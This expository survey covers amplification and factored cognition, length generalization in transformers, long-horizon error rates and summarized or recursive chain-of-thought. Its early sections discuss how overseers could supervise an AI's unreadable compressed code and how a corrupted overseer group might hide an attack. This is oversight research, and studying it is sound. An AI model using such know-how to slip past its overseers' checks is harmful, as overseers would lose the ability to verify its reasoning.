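Christiano expected that a low-bandwidth overseer could recognise a cat in a photograph, although this seems to be a clear case of tacit knowledge, since people do it instantly and find it hard to explain how. He formed this view after playing three rounds of a game suggested by a fellow researcher, Geoffrey Irving. Two debaters see an image and make opposing claims about it to a judge who has not seen it. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. When the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The argument continues until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano thought that the honest debater would win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in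 reverse, from pixels up to the cat.

OpenAI tested a simpler game by computer. The judge was a program that had to identify an image from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The image represented information too large for a person to take in, and each pixel represented one point in a discussion.

The game shows that a judge with a tiny view can settle a question about a whole image, but it does not answer Dai's objection, because the debaters see the whole image. They recognise the cat in the usual way and then look for reasons that the judge can check. In amplification no one sees the whole image, so someone has to know beforehand that ears matter and how to describe a pointy ear in terms of lines and pixels. People can do this for cats and dogs. A commenter on Saunders's post gave the example of two people who look alike. Others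 can reliably tell them apart but cannot say how, so the tree would have no list of features to check.

Even with cats and dogs, a single pixel does not always settle the argument. One person who played the game several times found that a single pixel could not show whether a cat had whiskers. Debaters could also agree that a spot was dark but disagree about whether it was a nose or chest fur, so the judge needed to know about animals as well as pixels. Where the method does succeed, it supports the other half of the objection, since Saunders cites the game as an example of a process very unlike human vision.

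### Notes in a code that people cannot read

The workers in the contract example wrote to one another in English. A system that runs for years would have to store far more, and could probably store it better in a compact code of its own. Christiano argues in *Learning representations* that it would be hard to have people supervise such a code, because their feedback is expensive and they would have to understand both the code and the reasons for it.

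A later proposal, approval-maximizing representations, tries to remove the overseer's need to understand the code. An encoder network turns an input into a code, and a decoder network reconstructs the input from it. If the input is a picture, the overseer compares the original with the reconstruction and judges whether the copy is good enough. Training favours short codes that still earn approval, so the encoder learns to drop details that the overseer does not expect to need.

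The overseer can also supervise a model that works on the code. Suppose the model has to change the code for a winter scene into the code for a summer one. The decoder turns the winter code into a picture, the overseer shows what the summer version should look like, and the encoder turns that into a code for the model to imitate. Alternatively, the model edits the code, and the overseer judges the edit by looking at the decoded pictures from before and after.

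A powerful code may pack so much into one symbol that its English translation runs to many paragraphs. Christiano therefore proposed building codes in levels. The bottom level consists of snippets that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message combines up to 1,000 of these, linked by pointers. A person assisted by many copies of a model can work with whole messages, and together they train an encoder that compresses each message into one symbol of a new code. A stronger model learns to use that code. The person then repeats the process with copies of the stronger model as assistants and messages of up to 1,000 new symbols.

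One symbol of the first code unpacks into up to 1,000 snippets. One symbol of the second code unpacks into up to 1,000 symbols of the first, and so up to 1,000,000 snippets. Each further level multiplies the maximum by 1,000.

| What the person unpacks | Snippets of English | Reading time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One snippet | 1 | 5 seconds |
| One symbol of the first code | 1,000 | 83 minutes |
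| One symbol of the second code | 1,000,000 | 35 working weeks |
| One symbol of the third code | 1,000,000,000 | 700 working years |

No one can read even a first-level symbol directly, but with the decoder a person could read everything behind it in an afternoon. At the second level a full reading is possible only in principle, and by the third it is out of the question. From then on the overseer has to rely on assistants, who unpack a symbol by one level and report what they find. A person can still follow any single branch down to plain English, but can't check that the other branches contain nothing important.

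Unpacking also shows only what the decoder rebuilds. The encoder can't keep everything, so it keeps what the overseer judged important at the time. It will probably drop a detail if nobody has yet recognised that it matters, much as clues were lost from the notes in Liu's chains of models.

The snippets may be too long for the security limit. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, an overseer can read about 20 words in five seconds. In Saunders's table, that falls between the 10 words of typical English that Christiano thought safe and the 38 that he thought unsafe. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic, but he saw no philosophical reason why it could not work.

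### Later assessments

Saunders came away more nervous about the approach, and warned that people will be too confident in a plan if they credit it with the advantages of both kinds of overseer. The high-bandwidth overseer thinks like a person, and developers could try some version of it immediately, but it is open to attack. The low-bandwidth overseer is the one Christiano expected to remain secure as systems grew.

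Another commenter suggested combining the two approaches by having a group of high-bandwidth overseers design the rules for a low-bandwidth overseer. A reader objected that a corrupted group could hide an attack in its design. The reply was that a smaller group might still be enough, since a tree of 10<sup>15</sup> workers could avoid a failure that would probably occur in a tree of 10<sup>20</sup>.

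Christiano called Dai's argument a reasonable but not decisive objection. Dai added a note that the post had used "corrigibility", roughly an AI's disposition to be helpful and keep the user in control, in a different sense from Christiano's. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well at all, it was about equally likely to rest on explicit rules that people understood or on a messier core learned from humans. He later added to the original proposal that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though the basic approach to security still seemed plausible.

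In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano returned to the question of whether large enough teams of people can carry out any kind of reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. The post tries to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Hubinger put the same doubt more plainly. Systems trained this way should be good enough to compete if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but they will not be if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. Critics of the approach grant that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but they worry that amplification has to divide every subproblem it meets, and that a single one that can't be divided can spoil the result.

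Research on meta-execution seems to have faded. A reader who searched the forum where Christiano's posts appeared found one brief mention of it in three years. Recursive language models later revived the technique of passing references to text that nobody has read, but their worker is a model with no two-word limit on what it reads.

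## Long arithmetic worked past the longest training example

Christiano's overseer has to work out how to divide each new input, whereas column addition is already divided into steps. A person adding two numbers on paper works from right to left, and each column contains two digits and perhaps a carried 1. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. There are therefore only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible columns, and all of them occur in three-digit sums. A pupil who can reliably add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers by repeating the same steps for more columns.

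A model that learned this rule from short sums would show length generalization, which is convenient to test with arithmetic. A computer can generate sums of any length with their correct answers, and researchers who train a small model themselves know how long its longest training example was.

### Showing a model the working

In *Show Your Work* (2021), an early attempt, Nye and colleagues trained language models on sums of up to eight digits with the working included. The working for 29 + 57 shows 9 + 7 giving 6 with 1 to carry, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8 with nothing to carry, and finally the answer, 86. On sums of nine and ten digits, the larger models did better with this scratchpad than without it. Later results were mixed. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models did well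 at the lengths they had trained on but not far beyond them.

A network can easily learn the rule for adding a single column, but finding the right column is harder. Nearly all language models are transformers. Each time a transformer writes a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to weight every earlier token, and draws mainly on those with the largest weights. To fill in the seventeenth column, it has to attend to the seventeenth digit of each number, in a row of digits that mostly look alike. People have the same trouble with Turing's rows of nines, and solve it with pencil marks. A transformer usually relies on a positional encoding, an extra signal that marks each token's place in the text. If its training sums stopped at sixteen digits, it has not been trained on the signals that longer sums produce.

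The network may also have learned a shortcut narrower than the rule, such as treating every answer as finished after seventeen digits. Like Choi's fixed-width circuit, this shortcut gives the right result at every trained length, so training does nothing to remove it.

### Borrowing length from a related task

In one set of experiments in *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to sixteen digits. They wrote the numbers and the answer backwards, with the units first. In that order the answer serves as its own working, because the digits and result of the previous column show whether there is a carry. The models still failed on longer sums.

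The researchers then mixed in two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. One was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark only where the carries fall. The training data still had no full additions longer than 16 digits, but in the successful runs the models could now do full additions well beyond that length, often up to the lengths they could handle in the related tasks. Long subtractions helped in the same way. Copying out the first number of a long addition did not, even though the inputs were just as long, so the models needed practice with long numbers on a task close to addition.

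The benefit was unreliable, varying noticeably across five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Transfer worked best when the longest examples of one task were no more than twice as long as those of the other. Cai and colleagues suggest that with a bigger gap the network learns to treat the difference in length as a feature of the tasks, which would be another shortcut.

Ordinary text seems to provide some of the same help. The researchers took copies of a small language model saved at different points in its original training on text and code. None of the copies could do the reversed sums at first, and the researchers trained each one on short sums. The later a copy had been saved, the further past the training length it could add correctly. A large language model may therefore need fewer long examples of arithmetic than a network trained from scratch, though a pupil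 doesn't need to practise marking 32 carries before attempting a long sum.

### A proof that short examples can be enough

Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, ordinary training on short worked examples produces a model that can handle much longer ones. Each of their problems consists of a starting state and a list of actions. The model writes down the state after each action, as a person might track the position of a clock hand.

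How far the learned method extends depends on the kind of action. On a dial with six positions, for example, only one turn takes the hand from position 2 to position 5, and the same is true of any other pair. For problems like this, a model trained on examples of a fixed short length can give correct answers up to length d<sup>c</sup>, where d is the longest problem the set-up allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If d were 10,000 and c were one half, the model could handle up to 100 actions.

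In the cup problem, a ball is under one of five cups, and each action rearranges all the cups. There are 24 rearrangements that move the ball from the first place to the third. For this problem, the proof guarantees success only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. At each step, the network has to attend to the last state it wrote and the next action on the list. Training concentrates its attention on those two items in the dial problem, but in the cup problem some of it goes to other items on the list, so the method breaks down sooner.

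The researchers also proved that a model can extend its own range on the cup problem. It solves problems of one length, trains on its own written solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long, so ten rounds multiply the length by about a thousand. People supply demonstrations only for the shortest problems.

The proof shows that training can find a general step-by-step method for a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding, on artificial problems with a fixed set of actions. In experiments with similar small networks, results on the dial and cup problems matched the predictions. The proof does not guarantee anything about commercial language models, which have many layers and learn from untidy text.

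The cup problem also gives a reason to write the steps down. Each step depends on the one before, so most theorists believe that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve such problems at every length in a single pass. Long multiplication doesn't require written rows in principle, because circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if they grow wide enough, but it is hard to find a network that has learned to multiply without them.

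### Problems where the working did harm

Written steps can also make a model worse at long problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Models had to decide whether each statement was true. Some learned to write a full proof first, and others learned to answer immediately. Both kinds trained on statements with proofs of median length or shorter and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

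The result depended on what the researchers call breadth (the number of different statements of a given size) and depth (the number of steps in the proofs). Models that wrote proofs, especially the larger ones, tended to do better on the two broad, fairly shallow sets. Models that answered immediately did better on the two narrow sets, by as much as 50 percentage points on the deepest.

That deepest set uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A person can see this by counting. Propositional logic has no numbers to count with, so a proof has to go through arrangements of pigeons and can become exponentially long. The demonstrations came from a program that searched in a fixed order and recorded every step, including dead ends. A patient clerk could follow each step, but nobody would choose to work this way.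 The problems in the other narrow set amount to checking whether a given statement appears in a list, and a formal proof again adds a great deal of writing to a simple search.

Models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes but did worse overall, mainly because many of their long proofs never reached an answer. The models had copied machine-made proofs, and a model that imitates a bad method also inherits its length. Even when these models reached the right answer, the proof was not always valid. Tong and colleagues caution that models trained by reinforcement learning to write their own working may behave differently.

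### A thousand steps without a slip

Even with the right method, every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then all n steps succeed with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 steps, this is about 37% when p is 99.9% and about 90% when p is 99.99%. A worker can complete about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s, where ln is the natural logarithm.

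| Reliability of each step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long.

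Checking each step can make a long calculation much more likely to come out right. Suppose a worker who gets 99.9% of steps right checks each one and catches nine mistakes in ten. The error rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. This works only if the second look is independent of the first, since someone who misread a 7 as a 1 may well misread it again.

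The frequency of checks also matters. If a perfect check is possible only at the end of the 1,000 steps, the worker needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 2,700 steps. With a check after every hundred steps, the worker repeats only the faulty stretches and needs about 1,100 steps. A task of 10,000 steps takes about 22,000 complete attempts with one check at the end, but only about 11,000 steps in total with a check every hundred. Relay's longest chain had no intermediate check.

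### Measurements of long execution

Language models do not have a constant error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

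Nearly all the models the researchers tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, the best of them (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3) had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models also became less accurate over successive turns, even when the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to a total that was already wrong.

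The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models did better with long records that were free of mistakes, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate. People usually get better at a repetitive task, and an earlier slip doesn't make them worse at adding 7 and 5. The behaviour makes sense for an imitator, because its training rewards likely continuations, and a page full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

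Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed the models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may have benefited from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning. For models that did not reason this way, deleting the old turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

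The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models could not manage more than six words. With it, the best models of 2025 differed greatly:

| Model | Longest list | Reliability per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
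| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |

The last column uses the simple formula, so it includes the benefit of any mistakes a model noticed and corrected. GPT-5 did about eighteen times as much work as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied reliability per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Problems are much harder when the model has to plan the solution itself. *LongCoT* (2026) contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. The leading models could do each step separately, but the steps depend on one another, and a solution can take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%, though newer models have since replaced both. The scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from slips and how much from losing track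 of the plan, but keeping a running total tests only for slips.

### Ten minutes of thought and a thousand days

Adding thirty-digit numbers repeats the steps for adding three-digit numbers over more columns, but a year of thought may not just repeat what a person does in ten minutes. In an online discussion of factored cognition, one participant proposed a thought experiment about this. Suppose a model can answer any question as an average person would after thinking for ten minutes, and the thinking time can be increased without limit. If someone set it to 1,000 days, would there still be any reason to divide questions among many ten-minute copies?

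The reply was that the short limit was mainly meant to save money on collecting examples. But that expense also means nobody would have the examples needed to train the longer setting, so it would work only if long thinking is made of the same steps as short thinking, as it is in arithmetic. Other kinds of learning only fit a curve to the examples. A model that predicts x<sup>3</sup> by averaging nearby examples does well between 0 and 10 when its examples lie in that range. At 20 it still predicts about 1,000, when the right answer is 8,000.

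The first participant suggested the model might work by simulating something like a brain, one small step at a time. If ten minutes takes 100,000 steps, then 1,000 days takes 14.4 billion, and each step follows the same rule. The other participant thought a longer run would reach states of mind that never arise in the first ten minutes. The model would then need either training examples from those states or a rule accurate enough to predict them. Both agreed that the answer depends on how long someone has to think before nothing essentially new can happen, which nobody knows.

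Human writing does contain the results of long thought but, as with a historian's finished book, little of the work that led to them.

### Copying what a person learned, or how

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation captures only the results of learning. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics). But it can't imitate his learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field nobody has written about. Joe's brain changes as he studies, while the trained model has fixed weights and would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its temporary internal activity and its notes.

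Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could also copy the learning. The practical question is like the one about long sums, because an imitator that had copied a way of learning should keep improving after its examples stop. Byrnes proposed testing this with a model that watches a game-playing program learn. Researchers would cut off the examples while the program is still improving and see whether the model goes on to play better than anything it has watched. Matching the best play it has watched would prove little, because the model could do that by copying moves without learning how to find them.

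One commenter reported a very small success. A network trained on examples 50 choices long learned to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and it kept learning about the machines up to the hundredth choice. The imitated learning rule therefore generalized past the training length, but it only has to keep a few running averages.

Byrnes had earlier put a harder version of the test to the researcher Cole Wyeth. It involved AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. A transformer would be trained on records of AlphaZero improving from beginner to grandmaster at chess. Then, with its weights fixed, it would have to continue the improvement to a level far beyond any human. Both agreed that this would fail with present methods. Wyeth thought that a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many practice games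 as AlphaZero. The writer Gwern Branwen described how a language model might do this for the game of Go, by writing out positions, looking several moves ahead, correcting its estimates and training on the corrections. Byrnes did not object to that design, because the training changes the weights.

Some of the disagreement is over what to call such a system. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and Wyeth wanted to build on that argument. Byrnes replied that an imitator with another way of learning added is no longer just an imitator, so the argument may not cover it. Wyeth meant a system that trains only to imitate people, but does so well enough to learn as they do. Victor Levoso makes a related objection to arguments of this kind. He says that if models sealed in a box for years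 would achieve less than people would, the fault lies in how poorly the models imitate people, not in imitation as such.

Another commenter, Alex, argued that notes could take the place of changes to the weights. A model that works out what a matrix is can write a clear explanation for later steps to read and build on. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail, though nobody had run the experiment at the time. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and a student can learn the subject in weeks because each chapter changes how they read the next. According to Byrnes, the model has to make sense of the whole book afresh for every token it writes, and its own notes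 only add to the text it has to make sense of. Alex replied that a model could learn through reinforcement to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and to look for another explanation when one did not help.

The results on long problems partly support each of them. In the proof by Huang and colleagues, a one-layer network uses its own notes to carry out long computations whose steps depend on one another, so the shortness of a single pass does not limit what the network can compute over many passes. But training had already put the rule for each step into the weights. Byrnes accepts that a model could run any program this way without understanding it, but doubts that it could acquire new concepts. In Liu's small worlds, models with fixed weights did learn unfamiliar rules from a written record, though the rules were few and simple.

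Much everyday work may not require new concepts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a context window and a good memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating a model during use tends to make it forget what it knew. Alex similarly thought a model might automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since its training already covers the fields such research draws on.

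## Long reasoning carried out on short pages

Most of the models described so far keep all their working in view until they finish. A person who fills a sheet of paper often copies the useful results onto a fresh one and puts the old sheet aside. Several research groups have trained models to work this way, with each page short enough to handle and no limit on the number of pages.

The simplest reason to split long reasoning into short pages is that it takes less computation. A transformer compares each new token with every token before it, so a chain of thought of 100,000 tokens takes about 5 billion comparisons. Ten separate pages of 10,000 tokens take about 50 million each, or 500 million in total. Short pages also keep the work inside the context window.

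### One page at a time

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use "summarized chain of thought" as a general name for the method, which others had already tried in several forms. It works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and starts writing its working.
2. At some point it writes a marker, a summary and a closing marker.
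3. Software starts a new page that contains only the summary. Even the original problem disappears unless the summary repeats it.
4. The model continues from the summary until it writes either another summary or the final answer.

Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a transformer can carry out any Turing machine's computation in this way. The length of each page grows in proportion to the computation's space (the amount of tape the machine uses), and the total writing grows in proportion to the number of steps. If all the writing stays on one page, that page has to grow with the number of steps. Many computations take far more steps than space, since a machine can rewrite the same thousand squares of tape a billion times.

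In the proof, a summary records the contents of the tape, the machine's internal state and its place on the tape, the same information that Turing's forgetful computer leaves behind at the end of a sitting. How often the model summarizes affects both how much it writes and how long its pages are. Suppose a summary takes 500 tokens. A model that wrote one after every step would write about 500 tokens for each token of progress. If it waited for 50,000 steps, the summaries would add little writing, but the pages would be very long. With 500 steps between summaries, it writes only twice as much as it would on a single sheet, and the pages stay short. The construction therefore keeps the working on each page roughly in proportion to the summary at the top.

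The model also has to be somewhat bigger for larger problems, because its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the space limit. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### Sudokus that take millions of tokens

To see what small transformers learn in training, Brösamle and Eckstein taught some to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. The program picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, writes down those digits and tries the first. Suppose a cell could hold 6 or 8. The program tries 6 and moves on to other cells. If it reaches a cell that no digit fits, it goes back to the most recent choice with an untried digit. If that was the choice between 6 and 8, it writes the cell again with only 8 beside it.

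The researchers cut the program's records into pages with about 512 tokens of working each. Every summary listed the digits given in the puzzle and the choices still open on the current line of search, and left out dead ends.

The largest models had 85 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. The researchers trained each model only on puzzles that the program could solve within a certain number of tokens, then tested it on 10,000 random puzzles and on the 100 hardest in the test set, which take the program between 1.1 million and 9.5 million tokens to solve.

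| Longest solution in training | Random puzzles solved | Hardest 100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 99.34% | 69 |
| 4,096 tokens | 99.96% | 92 |
| 8,192 tokens | 99.97% | 91 |
| 16,384 tokens | 99.95% | 94 |

The model in the second row solved most of a set of puzzles that needed at least 250 times as much working as anything in its training. The working for the longest puzzle fills about 18,500 pages. Assuming that any slip would have ruined a solution, the model made fewer than one slip per ten million tokens, a far lower rate than GPT-5's on running totals. However, GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically for that task.

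Models that kept everything on one sheet failed on puzzles much longer than those in their training. When training lengths ran up to 16,384 tokens, a six-layer model that learned the method well with summaries did badly on a single sheet even at those lengths. Adding two layers solved the problem at training lengths.

Brösamle and Eckstein call the result constant-space generalization and point out that it is much easier than length generalization. A hard Sudoku has the same 81 cells as an easy one, so the list of open choices never gets much longer and every page looks like the pages in training. The method would not by itself help a model trained on three-digit sums to add thirty-digit numbers, because longer numbers take up more of the page.

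### Three earlier methods

The Sudoku program determines exactly what belongs in a summary, but ordinary mathematics has no such rule, so a model has to learn what to keep. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 220,000 problems, cut it into segments of up to 4,000 tokens, and had another model summarise it at each cut. Models trained on this data see the question and the latest summary, write another segment, and then write either a new summary or a conclusion. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a seven-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) scored 44.0% this way, compared with 32.9% after training on the uncut reasoning. The gains were generally smaller for larger models, and on an easier set of problems the two largest did slightly worse with summaries.

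Having more room explained some of the improvement, but not most of it. A smaller model from the same family ran out of space on 32% of its attempts at the AIME when limited to 16,000 tokens on one sheet. Doubling the limit raised its score from 16.0% to 18.8%, while working in pages raised it to 26.0%. Yan and colleagues suggest that these models handle long sheets poorly because their original training used short windows.

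*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that carries forward part of the model's own text instead of a summary. The model writes 8,000 tokens, and software then deletes everything except the question, a short opening passage and the last 4,000 tokens before the model continues. Reinforcement learning encourages the model to put whatever it will need near the end of the page. Five such pages allow 24,000 tokens of thought, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way matched or beat the same model trained on a single page of that length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens of thought would take one H100 chip 7 months, compared with 27 months on a single page.

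Even without further training, existing reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept most of their usual performance when software deleted their earlier pages. They probably already restated their intermediate results often enough that the last few thousand tokens contained what they needed.

The third method, *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025), erases working once it is no longer needed. The model writes one marker when it starts on a subproblem, another when it is ready to state the result, and a third after the result. Software then deletes the working and the markers but keeps the result and everything that came before the subproblem. In one test, the researchers used Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about five houses and their occupants to work out who owns the fish. A model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens solved 97% of these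 puzzles with erasing and 25% without it.

Without erasing, the record of a single puzzle could reach about 151,000 tokens, far more than the window could hold, so the comparison mostly shows how much erasing saves. The saving can be even larger, as in one kind of logic problem with ten variables, where erasing cut the longest record from 151,661 tokens to 649.

### When a summary leaves something out

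A summary is good enough if the work can continue from it exactly as it would have continued from the full record. *PENCIL* turns this into three conditions:

- The next token has to be the same whether the model reads the summary or the full record.
- If two records have the same summary, adding the same text to both must leave them with the same summary.
- Summarising a summary must change nothing.

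The Sudoku summaries are designed to meet this standard. If one listed only 6 for the cell that could hold 6 or 8, the program would treat an earlier choice as wrong when 6 failed and might never find the solution, with nothing on the page to show that 8 had been left out.

Whoever summarizes unfinished mathematical work has to guess what later steps will need. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of guessing badly. Their usual training summaries covered all the reasoning so far, but in another version each summary covered only the latest segment, so the model learned to write summaries that dropped older results. They tested both versions on the smaller model, using the AIME, 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

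| How the model worked | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sheet | 75.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Pages, summaries of all the reasoning | 79.6% | 26.0% | 35.9% |
| Pages, summaries of the latest segment | 77.2% | 19.5% | 29.8% |

Dropping older results removed about two thirds of the benefit on both the AIME and the science questions. The difference on the AIME is too large to be chance variation between training runs, since three repeated runs with full summaries differed by only two points. The experiment only tested summaries that regularly leave out old results. It would be harder to measure how much a careful summary still loses.

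Summarising also takes practice. When a model had to continue from summaries without being trained to, its score on the science questions fell from 34.7% to between 26.8% and 31.9%, depending on which model wrote the summaries. Its AIME score rose with two of the summarising models and fell with the third. Yan and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to summarise and what to keep, and *InftyThink+* (2026) takes up that approach.

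Even a skilled writer will leave out some details that matter only later, as happened in Liu's chains of models. A person can go back to the old sheets, but in these methods the model never sees a deleted page again.

### Subproblems with pages of their own

Another way to keep pages short is to give each subproblem a page of its own. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models to do this. When the model reaches a subproblem it writes a call, and software opens a fresh page, or frame, that contains only the subproblem. The same model solves it there, opening further frames if necessary. When it returns an answer, the software closes the frame and copies the answer onto the page that made the call. (Other systems, also called recursive language models, use a program to make such calls over a stored document.)

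One of the paper's examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), where the arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result. The work could go like this:

| Step | Page in view | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | a call for square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | a call for double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | the answer 4 |
| 4 | square(double(2)), with 4 filled in | the answer 6, the last digit of 16 |
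| 5 | add(square(double(2)), 1), with 6 filled in | the answer 7 |

At step 3 the model's page doesn't show that the result is to be squared, and at step 5 it doesn't show the 4, whereas a single sheet would show everything.

The researchers generated many expressions of this kind, some using functions that call themselves, and trained two six-layer transformers on the same calculations. One was given only the current frame, and the other was given the whole record. The training records had at most 595 tokens, but the test records could be longer.

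| Length of test record, compared with 595 tokens | Correct with frames | Correct on one sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

By twice the training length, the single-sheet model was no more accurate than guessing a digit, which would be right about 10% of the time. The model with frames became less accurate only at the greatest lengths, where some frames were longer than any in training. It also stayed accurate when calls were nested more deeply than the ten levels it had trained on, while the single-sheet model got steadily worse.

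Yang and colleagues proved that the single-sheet model, a transformer that reads the whole record, can work out which frame is current and ignore the rest with only a few extra layers and a modest increase in size. In tests with expressions like those in training, it caught up with the other model once it had enough examples. They explain the gap between the models by arguing that training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, and that more simple rules happen to fit when the model sees the full record.

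The researchers tested this explanation by planting a shortcut. In one set of training expressions, a value returned deep in the calculation always equalled the final answer. The single-sheet model got every test expression of this kind right. When the researchers broke the link between the two values, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The model with frames had no access to the planted value, so it had to do the calculation, and it still got 87.3% right. The test was bound to favour frames, but it does show that the single-sheet model had learned to copy the planted value. Five more kinds of planted shortcut gave similar results.

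A short view therefore helps by hiding misleading clues, as long as it doesn't hide anything necessary. In arithmetic it never does, since double(2) is 4 whatever the larger expression is. But a short view of a contract can hide something necessary, as the shipping clause in the late-delivery example showed. The arithmetic models also learned from correctly divided records, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can find good divisions by itself.

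### Compared with a person at a desk

A person with paper could carry out every step in these experiments. A page of 4,000 tokens holds roughly 3,000 words of English, and people working on a long proof or an investigation commonly start a fresh page from a summary of the last one. Yan and colleagues draw this comparison but offer no data on how people do it.

The choice of procedure is less human. Sudoku players look for cells where only one digit can go, and few would spend weeks on blind trial and error. The model learned trial and error because its demonstrations came from a program. People do use nested subproblems, such as looking up a word and then another word in its definition, but they rarely go more than a few levels down. Someone with thousands of unfinished sheets in a pile would soon forget what the top one was for. In the recursive system, the software keeps the pile in order,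 so the model doesn't have to remember it.

Turing's human computer could work through such a pile too, because following fixed rules doesn't require knowing their purpose. But purpose matters when a subproblem turns out to be much harder than expected. A person would look at the sheet underneath, ask whether the answer was still worth having, and perhaps try something else. A model that sees only the current frame can't do this unless the call explained why the answer was needed.

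Short pages make part of the record easier to check, since anyone can compare one page with the summary it started from. Software can preserve the full record by saving pages that are no longer in the model's input. But at a minute a page, the longest Sudoku solution would take more than 300 hours to read. A reader can check the finished grid in a minute or two instead, but there is no similarly quick way to check an answer to a question about a contract.

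## Models that read very large inputs through a program

Short pages keep a model's own working manageable, but sometimes the input itself is too long. The most direct remedy is a longer context window. Some 2026 models have windows of about a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the novel's length at about 753,000 tokens. But a model that can fit a whole novel in its window may still answer questions about it badly, and many archives are far longer. Another approach is to leave the input outside the window and have the model write a program to search it.

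### Why longer windows were not enough

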